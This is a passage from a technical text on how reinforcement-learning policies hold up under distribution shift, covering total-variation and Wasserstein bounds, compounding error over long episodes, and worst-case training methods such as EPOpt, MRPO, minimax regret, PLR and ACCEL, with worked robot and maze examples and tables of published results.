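Suppose a manufacturer trains a hopping robot at a mass of exactly 6 kg, and its owner then adds a sensor that raises the mass to 6.5 kg. The TV distance is 1, as it was for the floors whose friction fell by 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.5 kg. If the extra weight just makes the robot hop slightly slower, and the loss changes by at most 0.04 per kilogram, the Wasserstein bound usefully limits the rise in loss to 0.02.

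A small increase in mass can raise the robot's loss abruptly if it makes the robot fall. Suppose the loss is 0.10 at any mass up to 6.3 kg and 0.90 above that, because a heavier robot topples when it lands. Adding the sensor then raises the loss by 0.80. If the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.90 over 0.01 kg, the Wasserstein bound for a half-kilogram shift is 40, even though the loss cannot exceed 1.

The table applies several shifts to this same policy.

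| Masses before | Masses after | TV distance | Wasserstein distance | Rise in mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6.0 kg | All 6.2 kg | 1 | 0.2 kg | 0 |
| All 6.0 kg | All 6.5 kg | 1 | 0.5 kg | 0.80 |
| All 6.0 kg | 5% at 10 kg, the rest at 6.0 kg | 0.05 | 0.2 kg | 0.04 |
| Spread evenly from 3 to 9 kg | Spread evenly from 3.5 to 9.5 kg | 0.083 | 0.5 kg | 0.067 |

Adding half a kilogram to every robot is disastrous if they all start at 6 kg, because they all cross the 6.3 kg threshold. If their masses are already spread from 3 to 9 kg, the same addition pushes only one robot in twelve over it. The TV bound holds in every row and is exact in all but the first, where it allows a rise of 0.80 but there is no actual rise. An owner who suspects an abrupt failure somewhere should therefore prefer TV, even though it often exaggerates the danger.

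### Small differences at every step

If the environment is drawn at random once per episode, a total variation (TV) distance of 0.001 between the training and deployment distributions can change the mean loss by at most 0.001, however long the episode lasts. If the simulator and the real world instead differ by 0.001 at every step, the change in mean loss can grow with the length of the episode.

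Let Δ be the largest TV distance between the simulator's and the real world's next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. Each episode has H steps, and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. Imagine running the same policy in both worlds from the same start, with the random draws matched so that the two runs stay together as often as possible. At each step, they separate with a probability of at most Δ. The chance that they have separated before step h is therefore at most (h − 1)Δ, and after that the rewards can differ by up to 1 per step. Adding up the steps gives

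$$|\text{difference in return}|\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}(h-1)\Delta=\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\Delta.$$

The limit grows with the square of the episode length because a longer episode has more chances to go wrong and more reward left to lose when it does. Dividing by the highest possible return, H, converts the limit to the loss scale from 0 to 1, where it is (H − 1)Δ/2 and grows linearly with H.

Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright. It never falls in simulation, but in reality it has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of falling and being unable to get up.

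| Steps in the episode | Limit on the rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.90 |

The damage accumulates only because the robot cannot get up after it falls. If it could get up in 10 steps, it would spend about 1% of its time on the ground, however long the episode.

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, tested policies for a gambler who bets on coin flips until she has $100 or nothing. In training, the coin landed heads 60% of the time. As they lowered this probability in testing, the success rate of the ordinary policy fell sharply. A policy optimized for the worst coin within a set distance of the training coin did consistently better.

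A small change in a coin's bias can ruin a gambler who makes many small bets. Suppose she starts with $50 and always bets $1. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, she reaches $100 before going broke with a probability of 0.88. At 49%, the probability is 0.12. The chance of heads differs by only 0.02, but an average game lasts about 1,900 flips. If she bets all $50 at once, the game lasts one flip, and the same change lowers her chance of reaching $100 by only 0.02. Her policy determines how far the effect of the shift accumulates, and the $1 bets leave her far more exposed to it even though they look cautious.

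#### Bounds for simulators fitted to data

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that the difference in return is at most H²Δ. This limit is about twice the one above because the last step of their proof is looser. They study a method that fits the distribution of simulator parameters to recordings from the real system and then trains a policy on that distribution. They prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible return in the real system is at most its shortfall in the training model plus 4H²Δ. With 1,000 steps, Δ must be at most 1 in 40,000 to keep 4H²Δ below a tenth of the maximum return.

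Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as recordings accumulate, if the real system is among the simulators and the recordings include the situations that reveal its parameters. Otherwise, several distributions may remain equally plausible. For example, recordings of gentle driving on level floors may not show how a robot brakes on a ramp. Δ is the largest difference over all states and actions, so the ramp can keep it large no matter how many level-floor recordings the maker collects.

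The theorem also assumes a training model that averages over the fitted parameters at every step, whereas domain randomization draws them once per episode. The two agree when the fitted distribution narrows to a single point. But a policy trained on a single point has the same problem as the hopper trained at exactly 6 kg, where any later change of mass, however slight, produces a TV distance of 1.

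#### A bound on deployment risk

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reach a similar growth rate using Wasserstein distances. Their measure of risk adds up, over an episode, how much value each action gives up compared with the best action in the same state. In deployment, the expected total equals the policy's regret in units of return. The shift adds at most

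$$2L_sH\,W_{\text{start}}+2L_s(L_p+1)H^2\,W_{\text{step}}$$

to the difference between this risk in training and in deployment. Here, $W_{\text{start}}$ is the distance between the distributions of starting states, and $W_{\text{step}}$ is the largest distance between next-state distributions. The constant $L_s$ limits how fast value changes between nearby states, and $L_p$ limits how fast the states reached in the two worlds drift apart. A different starting state enters once per episode, so its term grows with H, while different dynamics act at every step and contribute a term that grows with H².

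Abrupt failures can make $L_s$ very large. At the top of a staircase, two positions a centimetre apart may differ in value by nearly all the remaining reward. The bound also assumes that the distance between the states reached in the two worlds grows by no more than a fixed amount per step. This follows from the argument about matched runs when distance is measured by total variation, but it is an additional restriction when distance is measured in metres, and unstable systems violate it. If a balancing robot's errors grow by 10% per step, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre becomes more than a metre after 100 steps.

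Qian and colleagues tested the effect of shifts in two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking. The environment replaced up to 70% of the agent's actions with random ones in training and none in deployment. The gap between training and deployment risk widened as the share of random actions grew, which supports the claim that larger shifts do more harm. It doesn't show that the gap grows with H², because they varied the size of the shift and not the episode length, H.

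### Optimal in one model, poor in another

Panaganti and Kalathil also construct an example in which the optimal policy for the expected, or nominal, model is as bad in the worst case as an arbitrary policy, up to a constant factor. The agent can be in state 0 or state 1 and can move left or right. Moving left always gives a reward of 0. The agent starts in state 0, where moving right gives a reward of about −1 and leads to state 1. Moving right in state 1 gives a reward of 1. In the nominal model, the agent then stays in state 1 and receives another 1 each time it moves right. In the other model, it returns to state 0, where moving right gives about −1 again.

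With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are as follows.

| Policy | Nominal model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 98 | −0.5 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 |

Moving right is optimal in the nominal model, where it returns 98 more than moving left, but its worst-case return is 0.5 lower. For a general discount factor γ, Panaganti and Kalathil prove that this worst-case shortfall is at least γ/(198(1 − γ)). As γ approaches 1, this bound grows at the same rate as the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), which is what "up to a constant factor" means here. The constant is small, however, so the shortfall is only about half a percent of the largest possible return.

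The two models are also the maximum TV distance of 1 apart for moving right in state 1, because that action always leads to state 1 in one model and always leads to state 0 in the other. A smaller shift would send the agent back to state 0 only some of the time. If the probability of this is 1%, always moving right still earns 96, and it remains better than moving left until the probability reaches about 99%.

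A smaller shift does little harm because the agent can recover by taking a penalty of 1 and moving right again. The construction proves that optimality in one model guarantees nothing in a completely different one, but it doesn't prove that small differences are dangerous. Proving that requires a failure the agent can't recover from, such as the walking robot's permanent fall.

### The same parameters in a different environment

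Even if Q equals P, the loss can change because the same parameters no longer produce the same environments. Suppose the delivery robot stays in its original building, with 1% ice, but its tyres wear down and its loss on dry floors rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The TV distance between the distributions of floors is zero, but the mean loss rises from 0.0258 to 0.105, a bigger increase than ten times as much ice causes.

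If L′ is the loss under the new conditions, the total change has two parts:

$$L'(\pi,Q)-L(\pi,P)=\big[L(\pi,Q)-L(\pi,P)\big]+\big[L'(\pi,Q)-L(\pi,Q)\big].$$

The bounds limit only the first bracket. All of the change here is in the second, which the owner cannot detect by surveying the floors. The owner could add tyre wear to the list of parameters, but the robot trained only on new tyres, so worn ones would lie outside the training support and the TV distance would be 1.

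Comparing what an agent observes in training and in deployment can also miss a change. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera shows a mirror image. It sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so its first observations have the same distribution. The difference may show up only when the agent moves and the picture changes the wrong way.

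#### Five changes in one grid world

Wibowo and colleagues classify shifts by where they start and when they happen, which can be between training and deployment, during continued learning, or both. To test shifts during continued learning, they built a 30-by-30 grid world with ten obstacles and one goal, in which the agent sees only the cells around it. They trained three standard algorithms on the task. DQN estimates the value of each action from stored experience, and A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly using recent episodes. After 250 episodes, they changed one thing and let learning continue for another 150.

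The table gives the loss, calculated as 1 minus the success rate and averaged over five runs.

| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 episodes before the change | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| View displaced by one cell in each direction | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Start on the right side instead of the bottom | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Obstacles move one cell per step | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
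| Different rewards for moving, collisions and the goal | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Scores for the actions rounded before choosing | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Displacing the view by only one cell was the most damaging change for DQN and A2C. PPO's loss fell slightly after the same change because PPO was still improving, though it did worse than in runs without a change. Moving obstacles hurt PPO most and DQN relatively little. Wibowo and colleagues calculated an adaptation score from 0 to 1 that takes account of recovery time and final performance. Moving obstacles gave DQN its best score of the five changes, 0.84, and PPO its worst, 0.39. No algorithm had the best score for every change. Results varied widely between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

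These losses combine the damage from the change with the effects of further learning. New rewards do not alter what a fixed policy does, so it would reach the goal as often as before, and any extra failures must come from learning under the new rewards. If success is measured by reward, the effect on a fixed policy is still limited. When no reward changes by more than φ per step, no policy's return over H steps changes by more than Hφ, so its regret changes by at most 2Hφ. The effects of changed rewards therefore need not accumulate the way those of changed dynamics do. Qian and colleagues give a much looser limit, H(H + 1)φ.

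The experiment is less informative about sudden failure. Wibowo and colleagues report an "immediate impact" for each change, which is the difference between the last success rate before it and the first one after it. But each success rate is an average over the previous 50 episodes, so a single episode can move it by at most 0.02. The recorded impact of the displaced view on DQN was 0.016, although DQN's success rate later collapsed. The first averages after each change also include successes from before it, so the losses in the table are probably too low.

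Published results for fixed policies also depend on the type of change. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark in which a simulated robot hand works from camera images. Two of the methods, PIE-G and SGQN, had training losses of about 0.14 and 0.11. Large changes of colour raised the loss to 0.40 for PIE-G and 0.68 for SGQN, but large changes of camera position raised it to 0.84 for PIE-G and 0.49 for SGQN. Someone who tested only new colours would have picked PIE-G, which did worse when the camera moved. None of the 11 earlier studies that Wibowo and colleagues chose to illustrate their taxonomy tested a change in how the policy observes its environment or in how its hardware runs it.

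## Training methods that give hard environments more weight

If the delivery robot does badly on ice because ice was rare in training, its maker can train it on more ice. But the maker may not know in advance which environments will be hard, and the hard ones change as the policy improves. Several training methods therefore use the policy's own results to choose which environments to train on more. The early methods give more weight to environments where the policy has a high loss. Later ones use regret instead, which is much harder to estimate but avoids wasting training on impossible environments.

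### EPOpt: learning from the worst episodes

Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced EPOpt in 2016. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of simulator parameters from P.
2. Run the current policy for one episode with each set.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep only the worst fraction a, which is 24 episodes if a = 0.1.
4. Update the policy on those episodes, making an action more probable if it led to a higher return than expected and less probable if it led to a lower one.

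This approximately minimizes both the tail average and the highest mean loss over all deployment mixtures in which no environment is more than 1/a times as common as in training.

Training was unstable when Rajeswaran and colleagues used a small a, which discards most of the episodes, from the start. The policy mostly learned what to avoid, and it explored too little to find good ways of hopping. They therefore trained on every episode for the first 100 iterations and on the worst fraction for the next 100. The second phase also needs a good estimate of the expected return to compare each episode with, and performance dropped quickly without one.

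EPOpt runs only one episode per parameter set, so it cannot distinguish a hard environment from bad luck. Suppose the delivery robot dropped one parcel in ten at random on every floor. The worst tenth of its episodes would consist almost entirely of those drops, nearly all of them on dry floors, and ice would get hardly more weight than in ordinary training. Running several episodes in each environment and ranking environments by their average result would reduce the problem but require several times as much simulation.

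#### The hopper experiments

The first test varied only the hopper's torso mass. Policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over at other masses. The EPOpt policy trained on masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. It hopped well at almost every mass in that range.

This comparison doesn't show that focusing on the worst tenth helps, because the EPOpt policy was also the only one trained on more than one mass. A second experiment separates the two effects. It varied mass, friction, damping and inertia together, and tested each policy on a grid of parameter values. In the table, a return of 4,000 counts as a loss of 0 and a return of 0 as a loss of 1.

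| Training | Mean loss | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot with average parameters | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Varied robots, all episodes | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Varied robots, worst half | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Varied robots, worst fifth | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Varied robots, worst tenth | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Varied robots, worst twentieth | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

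Variety alone produced all of the improvement in the mean. Concentrating on the worst tenth of episodes then made the mean slightly worse, by 0.04, but cut the 90th percentile of loss from 0.66 to 0.29. The 95th percentile fell only from 0.70 to 0.60, so about one test in twenty still went badly. Emphasizing bad episodes did not always help, since training on the worst half gave higher losses in every column than training on everything.

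EPOpt also helped somewhat with a parameter that stayed fixed during training. A policy trained only at a mass of 6, while the other three parameters varied, worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than the policy trained on varied masses.

The second part of the method moves P towards Q. After each episode in the target environment, it raises the probability of parameters that would explain what happened. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a simulated target far from the initial distribution. Five episodes in the target were enough to find a policy that could hop to the end without falling, whereas training from scratch there would have taken more than 20,000.

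### When a better tail is worth a worse average

If there are only two kinds of environment and p is at most a, the tail average equals the mean loss in a deployment where a share p/a of the environments are hard. Training on the worst tenth therefore prepares the policy for a deployment with ten times the share of hard environments.

The delivery robot's maker could choose between the existing policy, which has a loss of 0.02 on dry floors and 0.60 on ice, and the cautious policy, which has a loss of 0.05 on dry floors and 0.20 on ice. Ice makes up 1% of training.

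| Tail fraction a | Equivalent share of ice | Tail average, existing | Tail average, cautious | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.026 | 0.052 | Existing |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.049 | 0.058 | Existing |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.065 | Cautious |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.136 | 0.080 | Cautious |

Choosing a = 0.1 guarantees a mean loss of at most 0.065 in any building with up to 10% ice, compared with 0.078 for the existing policy. However, the cautious policy performs better in deployment only if more than 7% of deliveries involve ice. If the robot stays in a building with 1% ice, the cautious policy has twice the mean loss of the existing one.

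A maker who knew the new building had 10% ice could train on 10% ice instead. Tail training is more useful when the maker can guess how much more common the bad cases might become, but not which cases they will be.

### MRPO and the distance to the worst environment

Jiang and colleagues objected that EPOpt sacrifices average performance because it discards all the better episodes. Their method, monotonic robust policy optimization (MRPO, 2021), starts from a bound on the return in the worst environment, $\theta_w$. Write $J(\pi,\theta)$ for the return and γ for the discount factor. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, then

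$$J(\pi,\theta_w)\ge \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}[J(\pi,\theta)]-\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}[D(\theta_w,\theta)]-\text{a penalty for changing the policy}.$$

Here, $D(\theta_w,\theta)$ is the total variation distance between the two environments' next-state probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits in the worst environment and taken at the step where that average is largest. If all the environments behave much like the worst one, a policy that performs well on average also performs well in the worst environment.

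The penalty can be too large for the bound to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the distance is multiplied by 2 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01² = 19,800, while the highest possible return is only 100. If rewards are never negative, the bound is uninformative once the average distance exceeds about 0.005. The denominator is squared for the same reason that H² appears in the bounds for small differences at every step, since a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds roughly to an episode of 100 steps.

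Jiang and colleagues found that a penalty of this size would leave very few episodes to train on. They also could not calculate D efficiently, so they replaced it with the distance between the environments' parameters and replaced the factor with a constant κ, which they tuned. The resulting rule keeps an environment for training if

$$J(\pi,\theta)-J(\pi,\theta_w)\ge\kappa\,\lVert\theta-\theta_w\rVert.$$

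With κ = 40, for example, an environment at a distance of 10 from the worst one stays only if its return is at least 400 higher. The rule keeps the worst environment and others that are similar to it or much easier. It drops an environment that is nearly as bad but very different, even though the aim is to protect the worst case. Jiang and colleagues noticed that bad environments were often far apart, and in practice they compared each candidate with the worst 10% instead of the single worst.

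They also prove that the worst-case return never falls from one update to the next. The proof assumes that the worst environments of successive policies have similar returns, which is close to assuming the conclusion, and it uses the original penalty. The version they tested has no such guarantee, so the evidence for MRPO is its experimental results. The table expresses returns as losses, with a return of 3,000 as a loss of 0 and a return of 0 as a loss of 1. The last two columns show results for their own implementation of EPOpt with a = 0.1.

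| Robot | Domain randomization: mean | Worst tenth | MRPO: mean | Worst tenth | EPOpt version: mean | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Hopper | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

MRPO had the lowest loss in the worst tenth on all three robots, but on two of them it had a higher mean loss than domain randomization. A larger κ shifted the balance towards the worst tenth. The benefit of training only on the worst tenth of episodes depends heavily on the task. On the walker and half-cheetah, it increased the loss even in the worst tenth. Each update used only 10 of the 100 episodes, and a policy that never learns to run well in ordinary conditions is unlikely to run well in difficult ones. On a cart balancing two linked poles, training only on the worst tenth slightly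 outperformed MRPO and clearly outperformed domain randomization in the worst tenth.

### Losses that are either 0 or 1

In one common situation, minimizing the tail average achieves nothing that minimizing the ordinary average would not. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, consider a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, so that its loss on each example is 0 or 1. If its error rate is e, then

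$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a=\min\left\{1,\frac{e}{a}\right\}.$$

If the error rate e is at most a, the worst fraction a contains every error, with correct answers filling the rest, so its mean loss is e/a. If e is larger, the worst fraction is all errors and its mean loss is 1. So the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest tail average. Earlier work had proved the same for a wide class of distributionally robust objectives.

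The result also holds for a deterministic policy in mazes that end in success or failure. A mouse that fails in 1% of mazes has a worst-5% loss of 0.20, whether its failures are all in mazes with the cheese away from the corner or spread evenly over every kind of maze. The tail average is therefore the same for a weakness that a small shift could expose as for failures that no change in the mixture of maze types would make more common.

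This problem doesn't arise for the hopper, because its loss takes many values, or for the delivery robot, because its loss on ice is an average over many deliveries. When the loss is success or failure in a single maze, one remedy is to group similar mazes and take the tail average over the group means, but this requires knowing which groups matter.

Zhai and colleagues propose choosing at random among several classifiers. Suppose there are five, each with an error rate of 10%, and no two misclassify the same example. Picking one at random for each example keeps the average error at 10%, but no example has an expected loss above 0.20. The average loss on the worst 10% of examples therefore falls from 1 to 0.20. To find such a set, their method trains classifiers one after another, giving more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong. Choosing among them at random spreads errors out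 without reducing their number, which helps a group that would otherwise suffer all of them but doesn't help an owner for whom every failure is equally bad.

The formula does not apply during training if the loss can take many values, as a classifier's confidence in the wrong answer can. But Zhai and colleagues cite earlier work in which large neural networks fit every training example perfectly. The average loss and the tail average are then both zero on the training data, so neither objective can improve the policy's behaviour on new cases.

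### Minimax regret

Minimax regret training weights environments by regret, which is how much better the policy could have done. An adversary chooses environments to maximize regret, and the policy learns to reduce it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that success in this game rules out the failure in their first theorem, where a nearly optimal policy goes to the corner instead of the cheese. Their Theorem 2 states that if training finds a policy whose highest regret is within ε of the lowest possible, then the policy's mean loss is within ε of the best achievable under every deployment distribution over the mazes available to the adversary.

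The proof has three steps. First, a policy that sees the whole maze could in principle take the best route in every maze, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. Second, the trained policy therefore has a regret of at most ε in each maze. Third, any weighted average of these regrets is also at most ε.

This guarantee does not depend on the hard share p, whereas ordinary training limits regret in hard mazes only to ε/p. But ε limits the mean regret in the theorem for ordinary training and the highest regret in Theorem 2. A mouse that fails in the 1% of mazes that are hard has a mean regret of 0.01, which may well be acceptable in ordinary training, but its highest regret is 1. Theorem 2 gives a stronger guarantee because it requires much more from training. It also assumes that the adversary finds the highest regret exactly. If the adversary's choice can fall short of the highest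 regret by η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a policy is within ε of the best under every possible distribution, its highest regret must be within ε of the lowest any policy can achieve. Protecting against all shifts in the mixture therefore requires minimizing the highest regret, whatever method is used.

#### When the policy cannot see the environment

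The guarantee is weaker if the policy cannot tell which environment it is in. The robot that must drive at one speed on every floor minimizes its highest regret at a speed of 0.5, where its regret is 0.25 on both floors. In a building with 1% ice, its mean loss at that speed is 0.25, compared with 0.0099 for a robot trained on that mixture.

For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the guarantee: the lowest maximum regret any policy can achieve, minus the lowest mean regret any policy can achieve in deployment. For the robot, this is 0.25 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.24, equal to the amount by which it falls short. The slower speed would be the better choice only if more than about a quarter of deliveries were icy.

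#### Why the adversary should not simply look for low returns

Adversaries rewarded when the policy gets low returns can choose impossible environments. The adversaries that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested in Cheese in the Corner did this. With most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes these adversaries collected had no route to the cheese, compared with 18% of mazes from the easy generator. The resulting policies failed even in easy mazes, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

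### Prioritized level replay and ACCEL

Dennis and colleagues coined the term "unsupervised environment design" for methods in which a program chooses training environments to suit the current policy. Their method, PAIRED, trains an environment generator to widen the gap between two agents' returns. Many later methods replace the trained generator with random sampling. They estimate the policy's regret in each sampled environment and reuse the ones with high estimates.

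Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of mazes, which held 4,096 in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. On about two iterations in three, it samples new mazes from P, runs the policy on them and estimates the regret, but doesn't train. New mazes with high regret estimates replace stored ones with lower estimates. On the remaining iterations, it trains the policy on mazes from the store and updates their estimates.

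ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds a step after training on a stored maze. It makes 12 small random changes to the maze, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and may add the new version to the store, so one useful maze can produce many similar ones.

#### Results at low hard shares

A rare hard maze can have a large effect on training with these methods because the policy is trained on it repeatedly. If only 1 in 100,000 mazes were hard, a PLR run would sample about 30 hard mazes, but it could keep replaying them for as long as the mouse ignored the cheese.

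In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization generalized well only when about 10% of the training mazes were hard. All the regret-based methods generalized well at 1%, and some did at much lower shares. ACCEL was the most robust when it used the exact best return for each maze, computed by a graph algorithm. This version did well in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share of hard mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000. PLR with an estimated best return was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

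The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, because they also simulate episodes they don't train on. Extra computation alone doesn't explain their advantage, since domain randomization performed worse than most of them in Cheese on a Dish even when it ran for much longer.

PLR cannot help at p = 0 because there are no hard mazes to replay. ACCEL cannot help either if its edits never move the cheese away from the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits to place the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no hard mazes in P. These edits extend the support of training, but only because someone chose an editing rule that moves the right object. In another variant, each edit redrew the type of maze with the original probabilities, so copies of a rare hard maze were nearly always easy. This variant did worse than standard ACCEL, which suggests that making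 more copies of hard mazes is an important part of ACCEL's success.

#### When the regret estimate is wrong

When the best possible return in an environment is unknown, the standard substitute is the highest return the policy has achieved there. The estimated regret is that highest return minus the policy's latest average return.

That estimate failed in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the hard mazes, so the mouse rarely gets a high return by chance. Suppose it could open three chests in a maze but always spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one. Its best and latest results are both one chest, so its estimated regret is zero. The maze therefore appears to be mastered when the policy most needs to train on it.

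With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests, and its adversary did not favour hard mazes. PLR was less affected. ACCEL makes more of the mazes it selects, which was a disadvantage once it selected the wrong ones. The same method worked well with exact regrets, so the fault lay in the estimate.

### Better estimates and larger environments

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains why older regret estimates miss the most difficult environments. Positive value loss scores an environment by how much better the policy does than expected, but the policy usually does worse than expected in a difficult environment. Another estimate relies on the highest return so far and has the problem seen in Keys and Chests.

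The paper's alternative, maximized negative advantage, estimates how much return the agent gave up within an episode. A neural network predicts the future return from each state. If the prediction is 0.9 when the agent stands beside the exit and 0.1 a few steps later, after it has wandered off, the agent has apparently lost 0.8. This estimate needs no successful episode for comparison. Overoptimistic predictions could give impossible mazes high scores, so the method assigns zero to any maze the policy has never solved.

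That rule assigns zero to impossible mazes, but also to solvable mazes in which the policy always fails, even though these have the highest regret. Such a maze can get weight only after the policy solves it for the first time.

The paper tests the estimate in mazes with a key and a locked door. The agent can walk around the door in most random mazes, so only a small fraction require the key. PLR did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key when it used the older estimates, but it was the best of the existing methods when it used the new one.

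Even a good estimate doesn't help with mazes that the sampler never produces. As the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, random sampling produced too few in which the key mattered, and replay methods did worse than the paper's own generator, which builds each maze while the agent explores it. Because the generator creates only the parts that the agent sees, it can learn which of its choices caused trouble. Training with it took about four times as long as with replay, so it is worth using mainly in larger environments.

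#### Measuring learning instead of regret

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid estimating regret altogether. They make a trial update to the policy on each new environment and measure how far the network's weights move. If θ stands for the weights here and the update is a small step of size η in the direction that raises the objective J fastest, then

$$J(\theta_{\text{new}})-J(\theta_{\text{old}})\approx\nabla J\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}})=\frac{1}{\eta}\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

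A large change therefore suggests that the policy has learned something useful. Yuan and colleagues present this as motivation rather than a description of real training, where a noisy episode can also cause a large update. The score measures how much the policy is learning now, so it provides no guarantee about worst-case performance.

On maze tests outside the training distribution, the middle half of PACE's results fell short of a perfect score by an average of 0.036, compared with 0.192 for the best existing method. Leaving out the best and worst quarters makes a comparison more stable, but it also excludes the worst failures. The mean shortfall over all of PACE's results was 0.172, which implies a mean of about 0.6 in the worst quarter.

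### What the convergence guarantee covers

Theorem 2 applies to a policy that has nearly won the game against the adversary, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. With neural networks on both sides, training can cycle instead of converging. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives a method that provably converges. The method fixes a finite list of environments, so the adversary only chooses their probabilities, and gives the adversary a bonus for spreading probability across them. With a bonus of strength τ, the adversary's optimal weight for each environment is proportional to $e^{\text{regret}/\tau}$. If τ = 0.1, an environment with a regret of 0.5 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a regret of 0.1.

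The adversary's problem then has a single best answer, which the adversary can follow closely if it learns much faster than the policy. The theorem guarantees that at some point in training the policy will be nearly stationary, meaning no small change to its weights would noticeably improve the result. This is a weaker condition than Theorem 2 requires. A mouse that always goes to the corner could be stationary in this sense even though a very different policy would have much lower regret.

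The version used in the experiments also departs from the theory. It keeps adding new environments to the list, uses a different learning algorithm, and sometimes scores environments by how much the policy's success varies instead of by regret. The guarantee does not cover this variability score, but in XLand-Minigrid, one of the harder benchmarks, the method clearly beat earlier methods only when it used it.

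### Is it the curriculum or the easy start?

ACCEL often begins with very simple environments and makes them more complex. Its success could come from the easy start rather than from selecting environments with high regret. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues published a benchmark designed to separate these two explanations. They trained five kinds of four-legged robot with 14 methods, for a total of 350 runs, all using the same learning algorithm and number of training steps. Eight parameters describe the terrain, including slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks.

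Two of the methods are controls that do not select terrains. One reduces every random terrain to a tenth of its full difficulty, and the other gives each terrain a random difficulty. A third method, Terrain-CL, follows common practice in robotics. It makes the terrain harder when at least half of the attempts succeed and easier when the robots do not get far.

The table shows the share of failures for two of the robots. The random terrains are at a quarter of full difficulty, and the new terrains are structured courses that none of the methods used in training.

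| Training method | Go1, random terrain | Go1, new terrain | Barkour, random terrain | Barkour, new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full difficulty | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Domain randomization, easy terrain | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, mixed difficulty | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Terrain-CL | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| PLR | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
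| ACCEL | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| PAIRED | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

On random terrain, the easy start explains most of the benefit, since simply training on easy terrain worked as well as Terrain-CL and better than ACCEL on both robots. On new terrain, however, Terrain-CL and ACCEL did clearly better than the easy control, so adapting the environments to the policy seems to help.

The ranking also depends on the robot. For Spot, all 14 methods had failure rates between 0.82 and 0.86 on random terrain. Terrain-CL was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best in 13 of the 20 combinations of robot and test, ACCEL in 11, and domain randomization at full difficulty in none.

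The mazes and the terrains are hard for different reasons. A mouse can learn to reach cheese in the middle of a maze as easily as cheese in the corner, and it fails only because training has given it too little reason to do so. Giving more weight to mazes with cheese in the middle solves the problem. Full-difficulty terrain is common in the robots' ordinary training, but they can rarely cross it. Even the best method failed on 81% of it with Go1, and the failure rates for Go2, Barkour and Spot were higher. A robot that falls in nearly every episode has few successes to learn from, so more of the same terrain would not help. Go1's best result at full difficulty came from Terrain-CL, which moves a robot to harder terrain only after it starts succeeding on an easier version.

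## Measuring the shift and the tail before deployment

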